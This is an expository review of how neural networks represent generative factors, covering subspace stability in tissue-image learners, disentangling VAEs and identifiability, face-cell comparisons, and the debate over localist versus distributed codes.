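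Real units can combine these cases. The covered area N/λ₁² is an exact function of two listed factors, but its linear R² is only 0.62. The remaining 38% of the variance could be mistaken for noise or the effect of an unlisted factor. Taking logarithms turns the quantity into log N − 2 log λ₁, which a linear regression on log N and log λ₁ fits perfectly.

A factor can also be important to the network even if its correlation with individual units is weak. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small network that learned to compute two properties of its binary inputs, one easy (a linear function of the inputs) and one hard (a highly nonlinear function), with perfect accuracy on held-out inputs. In the layer just before the output, the easy property accounted for more than 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. Even the units that carried information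 about the hard property tended to respond more to the easy one. For a single unit, 5% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of 0.22, which would look faint on a heatmap.

### What training on the outcome changes

Sankaran reports that the CNN represented β₁ well but not β₂ or β₃, and attributes this to the training target, y, which the paper says only β₁ influences. The paper's table contradicts this explanation, since it gives β₂ and β₃ weights of −1, equal in size to β₁'s.

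There is another possible reason for the difference. Adding the same amount to all three frequencies multiplies B₁, B₂ and B₃ by the same number and leaves the probabilities of the cell types unchanged, so an image can reveal only differences among the three. Their contribution to y, ignoring the common scale, is β₁ − β₂ − β₃. Without the part that corresponds to a common shift, this becomes

(4/3)β₁ − (2/3)β₂ − (2/3)β₃.

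A unit that tracked this visible part would correlate at 0.82 with β₁ and at −0.41 with each of the other two. A network trained on y could therefore represent β₁ more strongly than the others, even though all three have weights of equal size.

It is still surprising that any unit correlated strongly with β₁. The program adds a random field to β₁, and the field has a standard deviation of 1 at each point, while β₁ has a standard deviation of only 0.087. Where the field is nearly flat, a unit that measured their sum perfectly would correlate with β₁ at about 0.09. Sankaran's 2023 article repeats the other heatmap findings but not the one about β₁, which is best treated as unconfirmed.

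The target can't be the main reason cell number is so widely represented. N contributes only 4.5% of the variance of y, and it was just as prominent in the VAE and the random filters, which had no access to y. Changing the cell number alters a large part of every image, so even an untrained filter responds to it.

One clean way to test the target's effect is to keep the images the same and change what the network has to predict. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) did this in *What shapes feature representations?*, using images that combined one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They trained networks to classify one property and measured how well a linear probe could recover each of the three. The probe recovered all three above chance from untrained networks, with colour easiest, then shape, then texture. Training improved recovery of the target property wherever there was room to improve.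 Recovery of the other two got worse but stayed above chance, so the networks had partly suppressed the properties they didn't need.

When two properties predicted the label equally well, the networks represented colour more strongly than shape and shape more strongly than texture, as untrained networks did. Sometimes the less strongly represented property was harder to recover than before training, although it predicted the label perfectly. A factor's prominence therefore depends on both its usefulness for the task and how accessible it was before training. This fits the tissue simulation, where λ₁ was useful for predicting y and both λ₁ and N were plainly visible, though Sankaran did not vary the target to separate the two influences.

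### Aligning the runs

Units don't reliably match one-to-one across training runs, just as they don't with factors. Unit 7 of one trained CNN has no particular relation to unit 7 of another, even if both networks learned the same things. Sankaran therefore scores the subspace that the units span rather than the individual units.

The procedure first trains the learner B times on bootstrap samples (B was 20) and applies every trained version to the same images. Run b gives a table with one row per image and one column per unit. Principal component analysis (PCA), or a sparse variant of it, reduces each table to the same small number K of columns, Z̃_b. The axes may still point in different directions from run to run.

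The next step is a Procrustes analysis, which rotates all the tables to agree as closely as possible. It looks for rotations R_b (reflections are allowed) and an average table M that minimise

Σ_b ‖Z̃_b R_b − M‖²,

where the double bars stand for the root of the sum of squared entries. The algorithm rotates each table towards the current average, recomputes the average, and repeats. For two tables X and Y there is a direct solution. If the singular value decomposition of YᵀX is UDVᵀ, then R = UVᵀ is the rotation that brings YR closest to X.

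Suppose one run had learned colour and shape as separate units (c, s), and another had learned the sum and difference code (u₁, u₂). The runs correlate at only 0.71 when matched unit by unit, but the Procrustes rotation turns the second code back into (c, s), making the two tables identical. The rotation uses the two runs and no factor labels, so it shows that the runs agree but not which axes match the source factors. If both runs had learned the sum and difference code, they would already agree and the rotation would change nothing.

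The subspace stability score is the average squared distance between the aligned tables and M:

FSS = (1/B) Σ_b ‖Z_b − M‖², with Z_b = Z̃_b R_b.

Lower scores mean greater stability. The formula doesn't divide by the size of the activations, so it's risky to compare learners whose activations differ in scale. A learner whose units never responded would get a perfect score of 0. Stability is also weak evidence that a representation matches an outside reference. Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, measured stability differently across 2,463 configurations in seven domains and found almost no correlation (about 0.01) between stability and similarity to a reference.

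The reduction to K dimensions can also discard useful units. Sankaran scales the units before PCA, so suppose that all 512 have a variance of 1. A hundred identical units then form a component with a variance of 100, or about 20% of the total, while a lone unit that carries a factor found in no other unit accounts for 0.2%. PCA therefore tends to keep the identical group and drop the lone unit, even though it is the kind of localist unit an interpreter would hope to find.

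### Which learners were stable

Between runs, each image's position in the first two aligned dimensions moved least for the random filters, more for the VAE, and most for the CNN. With only 15% of the images for training, the learned dimensions were highly unstable and had little association with y. Larger training sets gave more stable positions. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports a similar contrast in sparse autoencoders, where features change between runs but subspaces recur.

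The 2023 article by Sankaran tests how close the runs are to being rotated copies of each other. Its first simulation uses a table rather than images, with 1,000 rows and 100 columns generated from two hidden coordinates per row. The "learner" recovers the coordinates by PCA, adds a little noise and shuffles the order. Repeating the whole pipeline for each bootstrap sample gave 95% confidence ellipses that, after alignment, contained the true coordinates 95.2% of the time. A shortcut that trains one learner and simulates the other runs by adding noise and shuffling did about as well, at 96.4%.

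On the tissue images, the two methods no longer agreed. Real retraining produced larger regions than the shortcut for all three learners, so retrained networks differ in more than noise and the order of their units. Some of the extra difference may be impossible to remove by rotation. For example, if one run stored cell size three times as strongly as another, Procrustes alignment would leave a difference between them even though both contained the same information.

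CCA, which ignores such differences in strength, compared the aligned dimensions with the source factors. For every learner, the canonical correlations fell quickly after the first dimensions. If the networks had stored all the factors in a rotated code, and the reduced dimensions had kept them, the correlations would have stayed near 1. So rotation alone doesn't explain the mismatch. A few combinations of factors were easy to read linearly, and the rest were weak, nonlinear, missing from the images or lost in the reduction. The study doesn't include a regression of each factor on all the units, scored on held-out images, which would show how much the reduction removed.

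The canonical correlations also differed between the training and test images, and were sometimes higher on the test images. The sets of images had different sizes, and CCA gives higher values in smaller samples, which could explain at least part of the difference. Sankaran suggests that some tables happened to get a favorable Procrustes rotation, but that can't be the reason, because rotations don't change canonical correlations either.

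### Selecting the dimensions that predict the outcome

The last step tests which aligned dimensions help predict y. It uses images that the learner was not trained on, because the training images would make the dimensions look more important than they are. The test uses stability selection, which draws many random halves of the data and fits a lasso regression to each. A lasso penalises the size of the coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. A dimension is selected if its coefficient is nonzero in at least a fraction π of the halves.

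If each regression picks an average of q of the p dimensions, the expected number of false selections is at most q² / [(2π − 1)p] under certain assumptions. With ten dimensions, an average of two picks and π = 0.9, the bound is 0.5.

Dimensions from the CNN were selected most often, as expected for a network trained on y, even though the CNN was the least stable learner. The random filters came second, ahead of the VAE. More dimensions passed the test when half of the images were used for training than when 90% were, because the remaining 10% gave the regressions too little statistical power.

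### Real tissue from breast cancer patients

Sankaran then applied the procedure to real images from 41 patients with triple negative breast cancer. Each pixel belonged to one of seven categories of tumour or immune cell. The images were cut into patches of 512 by 512 pixels, and the task was to predict the logarithm of the ratio of tumour to immune cells in each patch. Every combination of learner and reduction method except the random filters with sparse PCA predicted this ratio better than a regression on the share of pixels in each category.

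Supervision mattered less here than in the simulation. The VAE's dimensions were selected about as often as the CNN's, and the random filters had more dimensions with high selection rates than either. Sankaran interprets this to mean that the most conspicuous variation in these images also predicts the outcome. In the simulation, by contrast, more than half of the variance of y came from the three cell-type frequencies, which are hard to see.

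Real tissue has no list of source factors, so we can interpret the aligned dimensions only by looking at the patches at different points along them. In the CNN, the first dimension ran from patches rich in tumour cells to patches rich in immune cells, and the second followed cell density. The second dimension of the random filters followed the diversity of cell types. In a 2023 article, Sankaran reports that the CNN's positions for patches rich in immune cells varied more between runs than those for other patches, and advises more scepticism about those positions. The same network can therefore be reliable for some kinds of tissue and unreliable for others, which a single stability score for the whole subspace would hide.

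## Autoencoders trained to disentangle image factors

The variational autoencoder (VAE) in the tissue study was not specifically trained to give each factor its own unit. Since 2017, researchers have developed several variants meant to do this and have tested them on rendered images with known factors. In dSprites, a standard dataset, a white shape varies in type, size, orientation and position. Shapes3D shows an object in a room and has six factors: the colours of the floor, wall and object, the object's size and type, and the viewing angle. These factors are independent and plainly visible, so the images are an easier test than simulated tissue. Even so, the variants don't reliably match units to factors, because the images alone don't determine which axes are right.

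### What β and the later penalties add

For each image x, a VAE's encoder outputs a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ for every unit j. The program draws each unit's value zⱼ from a normal distribution with that mean and spread, and the decoder rebuilds the image from these values. Researchers usually take the means as the representation. Training maximises

E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

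The first term rewards good reconstruction. The second is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It compares the encoder's distribution for one image, q(z | x), with a fixed prior p(z) in which the units are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. For these distributions it equals

½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1).

A unit with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every image adds nothing to the KL term and gives the decoder only noise. Making the unit more precise increases the KL term. If σⱼ is 0.1 and the means have a variance of 0.99 across images, the unit adds log 10 on average, or about 2.3. This improves the overall objective only if the unit improves the reconstruction term by more than that.

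The β-VAE, which Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017, multiplies the KL term by a number β, usually greater than 1. With β = 4, the same unit costs 9.2. Locatello and colleagues explain the effect by splitting the average KL term in two:

average KL = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)).

Here I(x; z) is the mutual information between images and units, and q(z) is the distribution of the units over the whole dataset. A larger β therefore limits how much information the units carry about the image and pushes them towards independence from one another. Later methods adjust these two effects separately.

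| Method | Change to the VAE objective |
|---|---|
| β-VAE | Multiplies the KL term by β |
| AnnealedVAE | Keeps the KL term near a target that rises during training |
| FactorVAE, β-TCVAE | Penalise the total correlation of the units |
| DIP-VAE-I | Pushes the covariance matrix of the means towards the identity |
| DIP-VAE-II | Does the same for the sampled values |

AnnealedVAE is based on the idea that a network with little capacity will encode the factor that most improves reconstruction, and can add others as its capacity limit rises. Total correlation is the KL divergence between the units' joint distribution and the product of their individual distributions, and it is zero exactly when the units are independent.

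The four coloured shapes show that requiring independent units rules out some mixed codes but not others. The factor code and the sum-and-difference code both have uncorrelated units, so a penalty on covariances doesn't distinguish them. A penalty on total correlation does, because the factor code has a total correlation of zero and the sum-and-difference code has one bit, since its sum unit is 0 exactly when its difference unit isn't. But a code with one unit for colour and one for the product of colour and shape also has a total correlation of zero, because the two values are independent.

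### Why the data can't choose the axes

Suppose that an image has two independent factors, size z₁ and brightness z₂, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotations and mirror flips preserve that distance, so the pair

w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and w₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

has exactly the same distribution as z₁ and z₂.

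One drawing program could take z₁ and z₂ as inputs. Another could take w₁ and w₂, convert them back to size and brightness, and draw the same picture. If both programs receive independent normal inputs, any given image is equally likely to come from either one. A learner that sees only images can't tell which program made them, and no code can match the inputs of both programs one-to-one. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that even an infinite supply of images would not help the learner tell the programs apart.

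Statisticians know this problem from factor analysis, which models data as a weighted sum of hidden factors plus noise, x = Bz + ε. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2026) reviews it. For any rotation P, the weights BP and the factors Pᵀz fit the data exactly as well as B and z. The linear case has several remedies. One is to assume that the factors are independent and not Gaussian, since rotating such factors makes them dependent. Another is to assume that each factor has at least two "anchor" features, measurements that depend on that factor alone.

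Non-Gaussian factors are not enough when the decoder can be nonlinear. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that for two or more independent continuous factors z with any distribution, there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, while every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z almost everywhere. Their proof builds f in three steps:

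1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1, and then by the normal value at that percentile. This treats each factor separately, so nothing mixes.
2. Apply a rotation in which every entry of the matrix is nonzero. The factors are now Gaussian, so their distribution stays the same.
3. Undo step 1 for each coordinate.

For example, suppose two factors are uniform between 0 and 1, and step 2 uses the sum and difference. An image with factor values (0.9, 0.5) gets the new coordinates (0.82, 0.82), while one with (0.9, 0.9) gets (0.97, 0.50). The images differ only in the second factor, but both new coordinates change. Over the whole dataset, the new coordinates are again independent and uniform.

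The theorem implies that successful disentangling must depend on something other than the distribution of the images, such as labels or an inductive bias, meaning a built-in preference for some solutions over others. It doesn't imply that every trained network is entangled, or that an entangled network has lost information. An inductive bias helps only if it favours the axes of the process that made the data. For instance, the second drawing program might be harder for a network to learn because of its extra conversion step. Experiments are needed to find out whether existing methods have a suitable bias.

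### Twelve thousand models

To answer it, Locatello and colleagues trained the six methods in the table above on seven datasets, each at six penalty strengths and with 50 random seeds, for a total of 12,600 models. All had the same convolutional architecture and ten units. The datasets were Shapes3D, Cars3D, SmallNORB and four versions of dSprites, including one with random patches of Munch's *The Scream* as backgrounds.

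The researchers scored the models with six measures, including MIG and DCI disentanglement, and tried to predict the scores from the training choices. The method alone explained 37% of the variance on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, leaving 41% for the random seed. The paper concludes that the seed and the strength matter more than the method. Combined, they do, but strength adds only 22 percentage points to what the method explains. These shares also depend on the six strengths that the researchers chose in advance for each method. The evidence for the seed's effect is stronger, since a run with a good seed and a poor strength often beat one with a bad seed and a good strength.

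Variation between runs matters because the good runs are hard to recognise. Reconstruction error, the KL term, the full training objective and total correlation did not consistently predict the disentanglement scores. Choosing a method and regularisation strength on a labelled dataset and reusing them elsewhere was not much better. On the same dataset and score, but with a new seed, a model chosen this way did at least as well as a randomly chosen one in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9%, close to chance, when the score was different as well.

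Stronger penalties generally made the sampled values less correlated, as intended. The means, however, generally became more correlated, except with DIP-VAE-I, which penalises their covariances directly. One possible reason is that noise hides correlations between units whose means vary little. If two units' means correlate at 0.9 but each has a variance of only 0.01, and independent noise adds a variance of 0.99, the sampled values correlate at just 0.009. The penalty is then close to zero, even though an experimenter who reads the means would find a strong correlation.

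Higher disentanglement scores also didn't reliably help a classifier learn the factors from fewer examples. The longer version of the study, with more than 14,000 models and eight datasets, reached the same main conclusions.

### Why VAEs line up with factors at all

The best VAEs align their units with source factors better than they would if the axes were arbitrary. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced this alignment to a detail of the encoder. It outputs one standard deviation per unit and no correlations, so the noise in one unit is always independent of the noise in the others. Without this restriction, rotating the encoder and decoder together would leave the objective unchanged, but the restriction makes some rotations worse than others under that objective.

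Suppose that changing z₁ by 1 moves the image a distance a in pixel space, and changing z₂ by 1 moves it a distance b in a perpendicular direction. Noise with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ in the two units then adds a²σ₁² + b²σ₂² to the squared reconstruction error. The KL term penalizes low noise through −log σ₁ − log σ₂, so holding this penalty fixed also fixes the product σ₁σ₂ at some value k. The error is smallest when the more influential unit has less noise, and this minimum is 2abk. In the sum-and-difference code, the two units influence the image equally, and the minimum is (a² + b²)k, which is larger by (a − b)²k. With a = 3 and b = 1, the minimum errors are 6k for the original code and 10k for the sum-and-difference code.

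Rolínek and colleagues work through a similar case, a decoder with two units and three outputs, in which a 45-degree rotation raises the smallest error from 24.5k to 52.4k. In general, the error depends on the product of the distances that the units move the image. A rotation doesn't change the area of the parallelogram formed by these movements, and for a given area the product is smallest when the movements are perpendicular. In the original decoder they are slightly off perpendicular, so a small rotation would lower the error to 23.2k. For nonlinear decoders, the argument applies to small changes around each image.

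PCA also picks perpendicular directions along which the data vary by different amounts. The mechanism therefore favours a factor's axis only if the factor lies along such a direction. If two factors change the image equally, every rotation of their axes gives the same loss. For example, moving a disc sideways changes as many pixels as moving it up, so the mechanism does not favour horizontal and vertical axes over diagonal ones.

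A control experiment supports this account. Rolínek and colleagues trained a β-VAE whose encoder could output correlated noise, which removes the restriction and keeps everything else the same. On dSprites, its disentanglement score (a variant of MIG) averaged 0.12, compared with 0.33 for the ordinary β-VAE, 0.21 for a plain VAE and 0.09 for an autoencoder with no noise. Even the ordinary β-VAE was far from a one-to-one match. Scores varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.15 for the ordinary β-VAE, and runs whose decoders were closer to perpendicular scored higher.

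### When the factors are correlated

Rendered datasets usually contain every combination of factors equally often, but other datasets rarely do. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of foot length and body height. A model that gave each its own unit and drew the units independently, as its prior requires, would often generate tall people with tiny feet. Such people are rare in the training data, so the model would fit the data worse than it could.

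Their proposition assumes that the prior treats the units as independent, that the true factors are dependent, and that a smooth invertible map turns the distribution of the factors into the prior. Under these assumptions, the model can reach the best possible likelihood only if its units are entangled. The objective therefore favours the wrong axes when the factors are dependent, whereas it merely fails to favour the right ones when they are independent.

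For example, if two Gaussian factors have variance 1 and correlation ρ, their sum and difference are uncorrelated, with variances 2(1 + ρ) and 2(1 − ρ). Once rescaled to variance 1, they match the standard normal prior exactly. In a code with one unit per factor, the units have correlation ρ, so the code's KL divergence from the prior is −½ log(1 − ρ²), or 0.83 nats when ρ is 0.9.

"Entangled" in the proposition only means that at least one unit depends on more than one factor. A code could also fit the prior by keeping height in one unit and using the other for the part of foot length that height doesn't predict. But if the two factors affect the image equally and in perpendicular directions, the units of that code don't affect it in perpendicular directions, and the mechanism that Rolínek and colleagues describe favours the sum and difference of the factors.

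Träuble and colleagues found this pattern in practice. They made pairs of factors correlate in Shapes3D, dSprites and images of a robotic arm, and trained models with the same six methods. When size and viewing angle were strongly correlated, one unit typically followed the main line of the correlation and another the direction across it. The table gives their entanglement score, which is higher when two factors are harder to separate. A smaller spread around the line of correlation means a stronger correlation.

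| Pair of factors | Spread 0.2 | Spread 0.4 | Spread 0.7 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Shapes3D: median of other pairs | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| dSprites: median of other pairs | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Robotic arm: two joints | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
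| Robotic arm: median of other pairs | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The effect is large in Shapes3D and small in the other two datasets, although the paper calls the difference substantial in all three. Standard scores computed over all factors did not show it because most factors were still well separated.

The entangled models had nevertheless learned more than the correlation. One of them correctly reconstructed images with combinations of size and angle that never occurred in training. When its two mixed units were plotted against each other, lines of equal size and lines of equal angle formed a tilted grid, and the new combinations fell where the grid would continue.

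When two units each mix the same two factors, a few labels are enough to undo much of the mixing. Using 100 labelled images, Träuble and colleagues fitted a linear regression from the two units to the two factors and replaced the units' values with the regression's predictions. At the strongest correlation between the factors, this reduced the entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17, and using 10,000 labels reduced it only to 0.15. The method fails when the mixture involves more than two units, and linear regression doesn't suit factors without a natural order, such as object colour.

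Weaker information also works if it is available during training. The researchers trained the network on pairs of images that differed in one factor, without indicating which one. The training procedure estimates which units should have the same value for both images and averages each of those units across the pair. In a rotated code, changing one factor changes two units, so averaging either one would make the reconstruction worse. The pairs therefore contain information about the axes that is missing from single images. Many of the resulting models reached a perfect DCI score, even though the pairs preserved the correlation in the data.

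### Using jumps in the density

In 2024 Barin Pacela and colleagues proved that the axes can sometimes be recovered from single images, without labels and even when the factors are correlated. Their theory assumes that the density of the factors has sudden jumps, and that each jump occurs at a fixed value of one factor whatever the values of the others. For example, objects might suddenly become much rarer above a certain size, whatever their position or colour. Together the jumps form a grid. A smooth invertible decoder can bend the grid but can't remove the jumps, so a learning algorithm can search for a code in which the grid is straight and parallel to the axes.

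This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because a function that mixes the factors and still preserves their distribution would have to move the jumps off the grid and restore them elsewhere, which a smooth function can't do. However, the theory guarantees recovery only of the quantised factors, meaning which grid cell an image belongs to, and not its position within the cell.

In *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement*, Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) turned the theory into a training penalty called Cliff. It estimates the density of the units from each batch of images and rewards steep slopes in that density that stay in the same place along one unit when the others change. On Shapes3D, adding Cliff to a β-VAE raised DCI disentanglement from 69.7 to 80.3 out of 100. An alternative penalty, based only on the assumption that the range of each factor doesn't depend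 on the others, scored 70.6.

The researchers trained the models without labels, but chose the settings and the best seed using a disentanglement score that requires them. Cliff therefore improves the preference for the right axes but does not show how to recognise a good run without labels. The score is an average over six factors and ten units, and considerable mixing remains.

### What independence costs even with labels

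Labels for every factor remove the uncertainty about the axes, but Łazęcka and Szczurek (2026), in *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning*, proved that a different conflict remains. They consider linear transformations of a representation, pair each unit with one labelled variable, and examine how large the sum of the correlations within the pairs can be. The maximum is largest when the units may correlate freely with one another. Requiring uncorrelated units generally lowers it, and requiring each unit to correlate only with its own variable lowers it further.

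The table shows the highest average correlation between a unit and its own factor, for two factors with correlation ρ that the representation contains in full.

| Requirement | Formula | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Units uncorrelated with each other | (√(1 + ρ) + √(1 − ρ))/2 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Each unit uncorrelated with the other factor | √(1 − ρ²) | 1 | 0.87 | 0.44 |

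If the units are not required to be uncorrelated, each can equal its factor, and the units are then as correlated as the factors. If they must be uncorrelated and the correlation between the two factors is ρ = 0.9, each unit correlates at 0.85 with its own factor but also at 0.53 with the other. When the factors are correlated, units therefore cannot be both independent and exact matches of the factors.

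Which compromise is best depends on the score used. In simulations, Łazęcka and Szczurek found that DCI disentanglement and completeness improved as they relaxed independence, while another common score, SAP, got worse. SAP measures how much better the best unit predicts a factor than the second-best unit does. In the example above, the gap in R² is 0.72 − 0.28 = 0.44 for uncorrelated units and 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 for units that equal the factors. The perfect match scores lower because the other factor is also a good predictor.

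### Single face cells in monkeys

The strongest evidence that a disentangling network can find meaningful axes comes from neuroscience. *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons* (Higgins, Chang and colleagues, 2021) compared β-VAE units with recordings from 159 neurons in a face-processing area of the macaque brain. The monkeys viewed 2,100 photographs of faces, and the networks trained on mirror images of nearly the same set.

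The researchers predicted each neuron's response from all the units of a network and measured how far the prediction relied on a single unit. The β-VAE scored higher on this alignment measure than every other model tested, including a plain VAE, PCA, a large face-recognition network and a handcrafted model of faces. It scored about as well as subsets of the neurons used to predict the full set. Among 400 β-VAEs, alignment correlated at 0.96 with a measure of disentanglement that needs no labels. The researchers used just 12 neurons, each matched to one unit, to reconstruct recognisable faces that the network had not seen in training.

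They also tested whether the neurons' own axes mattered by replacing the recorded responses with random mixtures of them. Alignment dropped sharply, but the random weights were all positive and added up to 1, so each mixture was a weighted average of all the real neurons. Two such averages correlate at about 0.64 even if the real neurons are uncorrelated. Some of the drop may therefore come from the mixtures being similar to each other, and a pure rotation would be a cleaner test.

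The match was also partial. Several neurons often shared the same preference, and the β-VAE captured only some of the ways in which faces vary. Only about 10% of neurons had a single unit that explained more than half as much of their variance as all 50 units of the handcrafted model did. When 300 people chose labels such as age or gender for the units, an average of 32% chose the most popular label, compared with 12% expected by chance. This share ranged from 11% to 71% across units.

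Photographs of real faces have no recorded source factors, so the study shows that two learned codes have similar axes, but not that either code's axes match the factors that generated the images. The similarity is still surprising if axes are arbitrary, and it suggests that the network and the brain share a preference for certain axes that doesn't come from the images alone. In *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face*, Soulos and Isik (2024) found that human raters could interpret most units of a similar model and that the units predicted human brain scans well. But each point in a brain scan combines the activity of many neurons, so this result can't show whether single human neurons match single units.

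## Classifier units that do match a category

Because a classifier's training examples are labelled with the right category, researchers can check whether any hidden unit separates one category from all the others. Some units do, both in small networks trained on artificial patterns and in large networks trained on photographs. These units are the best evidence that ordinary training can produce something close to a localist code.

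### Selective units in small networks

In *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018) trained networks with one hidden layer on patterns with a known structure. Each pattern had 500 bits and belonged to one of ten classes. Each class had its own block of 50 positions, which were all 1s in every member of the class. The other 450 bits were random. The standard dataset had 50 patterns per class, and a third of the random bits were 1s.

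The network can identify a class from its shared block alone. A unit that sums the 50 positions of one block gets 50 for every member of that class and about 17 for a typical pattern from another class. The network had to output a 50-bit pattern for each class, with half the bits set to 1, so the targets were distributed codes.

Gale and colleagues counted a hidden unit as a local code if its activations for one class did not overlap with its activations for the rest. For a unit that turns on for class A, the measure is

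selectivity = (lowest activation for A) − (highest activation for any other class),

and it had to exceed 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some units did the reverse and turned off for a single class. The general formula in the paper is min[min(A) − max(not A), max(A) − min(not A)]. It gives a negative number for these units, but also for units whose classes overlap, so it can't identify them by itself.

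If a unit ranked the 500 patterns at random, the 50 members of a given class would take the top 50 places about once in 2 × 10⁶⁹ tries. This figure understates the likelihood of a match by luck, because members of a class share 50 bits and no unit would rank them at random. An untrained network of the same size would be a better baseline.

Every network reached 100% accuracy, and usually between 0 and 10% of its hidden units were selective. In the standard setting, the number of selective units peaked in networks with about 1,000 hidden units, and the percentage peaked at about 500. Gale and colleagues suggest that selective units use limited capacity efficiently and that very large layers don't need them.

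Networks also learned more selective units when there were fewer examples per class, and many more when only a ninth of the random bits were 1s. In that sparser dataset, any two patterns from the same class were closer to each other than any two from different classes. The selective units disappeared when noise changed about 40% of the 1s in the shared block to 0s, although patterns still had about 30 1s in their class's shared block, compared with 17 for patterns from other classes. The networks still classified the patterns correctly without selective units.

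One-hot outputs, with one output unit per class, nearly eliminated selective hidden units, though they might seem likely to encourage them. Gale and colleagues argue that a network needs only a few local codes and that one-hot outputs already provide them. This is plausible, because a hidden unit for a class is useful when its outgoing weights can store that class's 50-bit output code, whereas with a one-hot code the output unit can detect the class itself.

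Dropout, which switches off a random share of the hidden units at each training step, increased the number of selective units when the share was large:

| Share of units dropped | 0% | 20% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean number of selective units | 18.4 | 16.1 | 20.7 | 34.5 | 73.8 |
| Range across networks | 8–34 | 4–29 | 7–41 | 15–57 | 0–125 |

These figures come from at least 220 networks per setting. Gale and colleagues argue that localist codes resist dropout. If 20% of units drop out, a fully distributed code loses 20% of its information every time, while a class with its own unit is unaffected 80% of the time. The expected loss is the same, so the advantage has to come from having several copies of the unit. With 90% dropout, the networks had about seven selective units per class. At least one of seven copies survives 52% of the time, compared with 10% for a single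 unit. A distributed code can also be redundant, so the result shows that dropout favours selective units in these networks, but not that they are the only protection against it.

### Bowers, Plaut and McClelland, and Page

Researchers who call these units local codes take a side in an older debate about the brain. A grandmother cell is a hypothetical neuron that represents one familiar person or object, such as one's grandmother. In *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009), Bowers argued that recordings of highly selective neurons support localist theories. On this view, a localist neuron can respond weakly to similar faces and still code for only one.

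Plaut and McClelland replied that saying a unit "codes for" something confuses the unit's activity with where the network stores its knowledge. In the reading model from the first section, the word "blur" activates its own word unit strongly and the unit for "blue" weakly, so the activity is spread across units. But the knowledge that the letters t, i, m and e form a word is in the connections of a single unit. If that unit is deleted, the model no longer recognizes "time" as a word. Spread-out activity can therefore come from locally stored knowledge, and recordings of activity don't show where the knowledge is.

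This objection applies to the small networks. Gale and colleagues recorded activations but did not remove the selective units to see whether the network could still classify the patterns. In a layer of 500 units with about 20 selective ones, the other 480 may together represent the same classes. The count therefore shows that one can read some classes from a single unit, but not that the knowledge of a class is in that unit.

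Plaut and McClelland's objection about sampling is weaker here. They discuss a study in which one of 850 neurons responded strongly to only one of 27 faces, and point out that untested faces might also have activated it. Another group had estimated that each neuron in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory, responds to 50 to 150 objects. Gale and colleagues could test every pattern in their dataset, so no items in the network's task were left untested.

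Plaut and McClelland also asked which things are supposed to have their own units. People recognise a piece of toast they have never seen before, so they can't be relying on a unit for that piece. The unit could be for toast in general, but there are many kinds of toast, and some differences matter only in some situations. If each remembered piece has its own unit and all of them help to recognise the next one, the knowledge is distributed. Bowers, in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, answers that the theory covers only familiar items and that nobody proposed neurons for novel ones. That excludes the new piece of toast but doesn't specify which familiar categories should have units. This problem doesn't arise with an artificial classifier because the experimenter chooses the categories.

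Page (2000) defended localist models on different grounds in *Connectionist modelling in psychology*, defining them by the presence of localist units, not the absence of distributed ones. In a localist model of words, every familiar word has at least one unit that responds more to it than to any other word. Plaut and McClelland, in *Stipulating Versus Discovering Representations*, objected that such units are too easy to write into a model, and that researchers learn more by letting training find the representation. Training did produce selective units in Gale and colleagues' networks, which partly meets this objection, but their paper doesn't report whether every class had one, as Page's definition requires.

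*Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices, and complementary-learning systems* (Page, 2017) tested a common argument for distributed codes. Abbott, Rolls and Tovee (1996) recorded from 14 face-responsive neurons in monkeys and found that the number of faces that could be told apart grew exponentially with the number of neurons. They concluded that the code was truly distributed. Page built a localist network with 110 output units, one for each of 110 face photographs. Each unit's activation depended on how close the current face was to its own, with some noise and competition between units. The network classified every face correctly.

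Page then measured small groups of units, leaving out the unit for the face on display. The number of distinguishable faces again grew exponentially with the number of units. Each unit added between 0.23 and 0.4 bits of information, compared with 0.35 to 0.5 bits for the monkeys' neurons. The remaining units are informative because a unit for one face also responds in an orderly way to similar faces. The localist network scored 0.85 on a sparseness index where values above 0.60 supposedly indicate a very distributed code, so this test also failed to identify the network as localist.

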